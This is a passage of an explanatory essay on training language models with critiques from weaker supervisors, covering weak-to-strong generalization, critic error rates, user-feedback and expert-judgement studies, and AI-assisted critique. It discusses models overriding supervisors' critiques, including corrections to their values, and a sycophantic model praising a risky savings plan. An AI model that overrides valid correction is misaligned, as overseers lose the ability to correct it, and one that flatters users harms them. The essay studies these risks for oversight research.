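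These gains may not carry over to other models. "Critique-Guided Distillation" reports that Critique-GRPO lowered the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 34.1% to 31.9%, while training on rewards alone raised it to 45.4%. The critiques in that test revealed the reference answer, but that probably doesn't fully explain the poor result, since Zhang and colleagues improved their model with a version of Critique-GRPO whose critiques also revealed the answer.

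Zhang and colleagues also tested false critiques by swapping "correct" and "incorrect" in the critics' conclusions. They report that the model's output became erratic and its performance declined, but they give no figures. The result seems to conflict with the calculation above, in which a spoiled refinement has no effect. The source of the reward may explain this. In the version with full critiques, the algorithm takes the reward for a first attempt from the critic's verdict. If it did so in this test too, reversing the verdict would have rewarded wrong answers and withheld the reward from right ones. A correctness reward protects against a mistaken critic only if it comes from another source, such as a known answer or a test.

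## Can weaker supervisors train stronger models with critiques?

Critiques from a weaker model have improved a stronger one in small experiments, but the training methods used known answers to remove bad critiques, and supervisors who cannot tell whether a proof is right do not have those answers. The error fraction, ε, should also rise as models become more capable than their supervisors, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot and critics may object to correct work they do not understand.

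Suppose that every output gets one critique. Let *w* be the share of outputs with a real fault, *d* the chance that the critic correctly criticises a faulty output instead of approving it, and *u* the chance that the critic objects to a sound one. Then

ε = *w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)*u*

The figures in this table are invented. The last column leaves out approvals and gives the share of objections that are mistaken.

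| Situation | *w* | *d* | *u* | ε | Mistaken objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, competent critic | 60% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Strong model, equally competent critic | 10% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Strong model, critic who can't follow its work | 10% | 30% | 40% | 43% | 92% |

In the second row, the critic is as good as before, but half of its objections are wrong because there is less to correct. In the third, a model that acted on every objection would nearly always make its work worse. Nobody seems to have measured how ε changes as the gap between critic and model widens. There is some evidence for the fall in *d*, since the experienced programmers in the study by McAleese and colleagues already missed many bugs that models caught.

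### Training on a weaker model's labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this problem by using a small model in place of the human supervisor. They chose tasks with known answers so they could measure the supervisor's mistakes and what the stronger model learned from them.

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes.
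2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best result it could reach, its ceiling.

Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap. The models came from the GPT-4 family and were trained with vastly different amounts of computing power.

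| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were closer in size | Training a series of models of increasing size, each on the last one's labels |
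| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra fine-tuning without labels, though most of the gap remained |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. But recovery was poorest on human preferences, the closest of these tasks to a critic's job of judging whether an answer is good.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Their rate of agreement with their supervisors was often higher than the supervisors' accuracy, which is possible only if they shared some errors. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must make the same mistake on at least 10% of the examples, so the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

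When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised recovery on the language tests by about 15 points, but finding that peak requires the correct labels.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, which fits larger models' tendency to resist false claims. This may not hold when the supervisors are human. Burns and colleagues point out that a small model's mistakes may be hard for a larger model to imitate, but future models will probably have learned a lot about how people think and err, which could make human mistakes easier to imitate. Their first tests suggest that students learn less well when the supervisor's errors are easy to copy.

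Theoretical work partly explains both the success and its limits. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that in its framework, more weak labels do not guarantee that the student converges on the right answer, because the labels and the student's earlier training are both biased. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training for too long on weak labels. However, it proves that under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree. In that case, the improvement comes from the student's disagreements with its teacher.

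### Critiques instead of labels

A critic can help without solving the problem. For example, someone who couldn't write a program may still give useful advice, such as "Check what happens when the list is empty." *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* uses this argument to justify replacing labels from weak supervisors with critiques from them. The researchers first tested the idea without training. A strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it.

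| Test | One attempt, no critique | One attempt, revised after a critique | Best of 16, no critiques | Best of 16, revised after critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

"Best of 16" counts a question as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. The critic on the AIME problems solved only 40% of them in one attempt, yet a model that solved 72% improved with its critiques, though by only two problems out of 60. The researchers didn't test how much the stronger model would improve by revising without a critique, so some of the gains may come from revision alone.

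Bad critiques could cancel the benefit. The researchers looked for critiques that had led the strong model to abandon a correct answer, then reused one of them for several attempts at the same question. With four attempts, the model solved 68.2% of the GPQA questions at least once, compared with 74.8% without critiques. Reusing a randomly chosen critique gave 72.2%, so part of the drop came from giving every attempt the same advice. On IFEval, the model still scored 81.6% with the worst critiques, compared with 72.3% without any.

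The researchers then trained models by self-distillation on the critiques. For science questions, Qwen3-1.7B critiqued the work of Qwen3-4B, which trained on 129 questions. Its average accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training, a final gain of about one question. Stopping at the peak would require knowing the correct answers, as in the experiments with weak labels. Training worked better for instruction following. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, improved from 61.6% to 68.7% on IFEval with a much smaller critic and kept the gain.

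The training used only critiques that led to a correct revision, so much of the supervision came from the known answers. When nobody can check the work, misleading critiques can't be filtered out this way, and the model would be trained on them too. The paper also doesn't report results for training the strong model on the weak model's own answers, so it is not yet clear that critiques are better than such labels.

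*Critique-GRPO* (2025) has the same limitation. Qwen3-8B learned from refinements written by its less capable base version and improved by 12.3% on average, reaching 65.6%. But the critiques used to produce those refinements included the correct answers, and the model reached 63.8% when trained on rewards alone.

### The override dilemma

To surpass a weak supervisor, a model has to override some of the supervisor's mistakes. But a model that relies on its own judgement in this way may also override valid criticism, including criticism of its values or of faults it cannot detect.

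The cost is easy to calculate for tasks with two possible answers. Let *a* be the supervisor's accuracy, *r* the share of the supervisor's correct labels that the student follows, and *m* the share of mistaken ones that it follows. Then

student's accuracy = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time. A student that follows 95% of the correct labels and 50% of the mistaken ones is right 86% of the time. A student that follows 80% of the correct labels and 20% of the mistaken ones is right 80% of the time, no better than its supervisor. The second student overrides more mistakes than the first, but it overrides as many correct labels as mistaken ones.

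Counting how often a model disagrees with its supervisor doesn't show whether it is rejecting mistaken critiques or rejecting critiques at random. Suppose a person writes 100 critiques, 30 of them mistaken, and the model rejects 30. It may have rejected exactly the mistaken ones, or it may have rejected 30 at random, in which case about 21 of them were valid. The person believed all 100 critiques when writing them, so each rejection looks to them like an error by the model.

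Checking even a few rejected critiques would help a great deal. If an expert examines ten and finds all ten mistaken, the model is almost certainly not rejecting critiques at random, because the chance of that result would then be less than two in a million. But experts can mostly check only critiques about facts and calculations, so a model that does well on this test may still reject good critiques of its values.

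Suppose a model has learned to please users and praises a woman's plan to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant. A critic writes, "You should have warned her about the risk." If the model treats agreement as a sign of a helpful answer, it will judge the critique wrong by the very standard the critic is trying to correct. The model's good record on arithmetic is weak evidence that this standard is right.

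Burns and colleagues provide the best experimental case for letting models discount feedback. Ordinary fine-tuning penalises the student for disagreeing with a label, so they added a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when those contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery on the language tests from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes and still followed most of the correct labels.

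This method depends on the student's confident predictions being mostly right. It had little effect or hurt performance on some tests, such as those where larger models were less accurate even after training on correct labels. Making a model more confident in such cases presumably reinforces its errors. The large gains were on language tests where the student already had much of the necessary knowledge, and the researchers had no comparable success with human preferences.

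Deferring to critics can make sense even when they are sometimes wrong, because it makes mistakes easier to reverse. If a model follows a mistaken critique and somebody later discovers the mistake, a new critique can correct it. A model that has learned to override its critics may also override the correction. Being able to reverse mistakes matters most for values, where supervisors may take a long time to notice them.

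This argument assumes that somebody eventually notices the bad advice. If the critics cannot follow the work, as in the third row of the table of invented critics, the model may be trained on bad advice for years without anyone finding out. A developer who insists on deference therefore still has to keep ε low.

### What can human feedback add?

Deferring to critics also makes more sense if they know something the model does not. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tried to measure whether they do by comparing revisions that models wrote with and without feedback. They did not train any model on the feedback.

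The researchers took 500 difficult requests and good answers to them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash put an error into each answer in four ways, giving 2,000 flawed answers. For instance, it might swap a cause with its effect, or remove the condition from a command so that the command deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. It also wrote comments about each error as a simulated user. Two models then revised the answers, and a stronger model judged whether the revisions fixed the error.

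| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Full feedback raised the share of errors fixed by 9 percentage points for the stronger model and 32 for the weaker one. Even a bare statement that something was wrong gave about a third of the benefit, though the two vaguer kinds of feedback were tested on a smaller sample.

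These figures show how useful a valid comment can be, but not that people notice things that models cannot. The model that wrote the comments knew about the errors because it had just inserted them. The same model served as the stronger reviser, and it missed some of those errors when it no longer had that information. Every comment was supposed to be valid, so the experiment also did not test how well the models would handle mistaken ones.

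The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 critical comments from logs of real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash had first removed comments that it judged to express only a personal preference. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% of the issues with the comments and 70% without them, while Qwen3-8B resolved 53% with them and 26% without. But an issue counted as resolved if the judge decided that the revision addressed the user's comment, so a revision that followed a mistaken comment could count as a success. The judge also agreed poorly with human annotators on these conversations, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the deliberately flawed answers.

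In a further experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues took pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose the better one. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error by itself, but only 72.2% when it had needed feedback to do so. Models are apparently worse at recognising a good correction when they could not have made it themselves. A model that accepts or rejects critiques by its own judgement would therefore tend to reject some of the critiques it needs most.

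### When there is no answer key

Much of the work people hope to supervise has no single right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experts would prefer. The test measures judgement of proposals, not critiques, but a good critic of research needs that judgement.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the researcher's preference 77% of the time.

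The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most models did no better than guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. A model with this bias would have a consistent reason to reject an expert's critiques of proposals that answered the question neatly but weren't worth pursuing.

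The human results also give a reason not to rely on a single critic. Before discussion, researchers agreed with other experts only 53% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Discussion alone didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, which were 65 of the 353 comparisons. The 77% figure comes from further limiting these to pairs with a large difference in scores. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so they might agree more if they had longer.

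The test also measures agreement with experts rather than correctness, so an answer based on a real flaw that the experts had missed would count as wrong. Still, there is no evidence here that the models disagreed with experts because their judgement was better. A developer who let them override expert critiques of research plans would be trusting them on a task where most of them cannot predict what experts think.

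The evidence supports letting a model discount criticism about matters that someone can check, once audits show that it does so well. It should normally defer to critics on what people want and on questions where its own judgement is no better than chance. Many critiques combine a checkable claim with a preference. Suppose a critic of the summary about the boyfriend writes, "Leave out his denial, because he admitted it, and keep the summary to one sentence." The model should shorten the summary but point out that the post says he denied it, so that someone else can decide who is right.

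### Giving critics an assistant

Supervisors could also use models to help write better critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to criticise summaries of one aspect of a longer text. In one example, the summary gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game.

People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. They were also 50% more likely to find flaws that other people had planted in misleading summaries. Larger models generally wrote more helpful critiques of their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. If that trend continues, critiques from models could slow the rise in ε as models improve.

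But assistance also partly replaced people's own search for flaws. Assisted people found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and most of the flaws they reported came directly from the model. They used about as many of its critiques as unassisted people found flaws in total, so they must have added only about half as many of their own.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models recognised a flawed answer with how well they explained the flaw. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up with recognition as models grew, so larger models may still detect flaws that their critiques leave out. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* that models criticised answers less accurately on questions where their own repeated answers disagreed most, and that they found it especially hard to criticise their own answers. Both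 studies used models that are now old, but the user-feedback study found a similar weakness in much newer ones.

An assistant can also introduce new errors, and the contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments left in some of its imaginary bugs. A contractor who does not fully understand a program has little reason to delete a plausible but false complaint about it. The complaint then enters the training data with a person's approval, which may lead a later reviewer to trust it more.

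An assistant may make the faults it misses harder for critics to catch. A critic who has received a convincing list of problems may stop looking for others. If the assistant is a copy of the model in training, its list will tend to omit the faults that the model cannot detect in its own work. Thousands of critics can also use the same assistant, so mistakes that would have varied from person to person become shared, and collecting more data does not average them out.

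Critics can keep some independence by writing down their own objections before they see the assistant's. Developers could also have some critics work without the assistant on a random sample of outputs, then ask experts to examine where the assisted and unassisted critiques differ. This would show whether the assistant was finding real faults or just making the critics agree with it, although it would take more of the experts' time.
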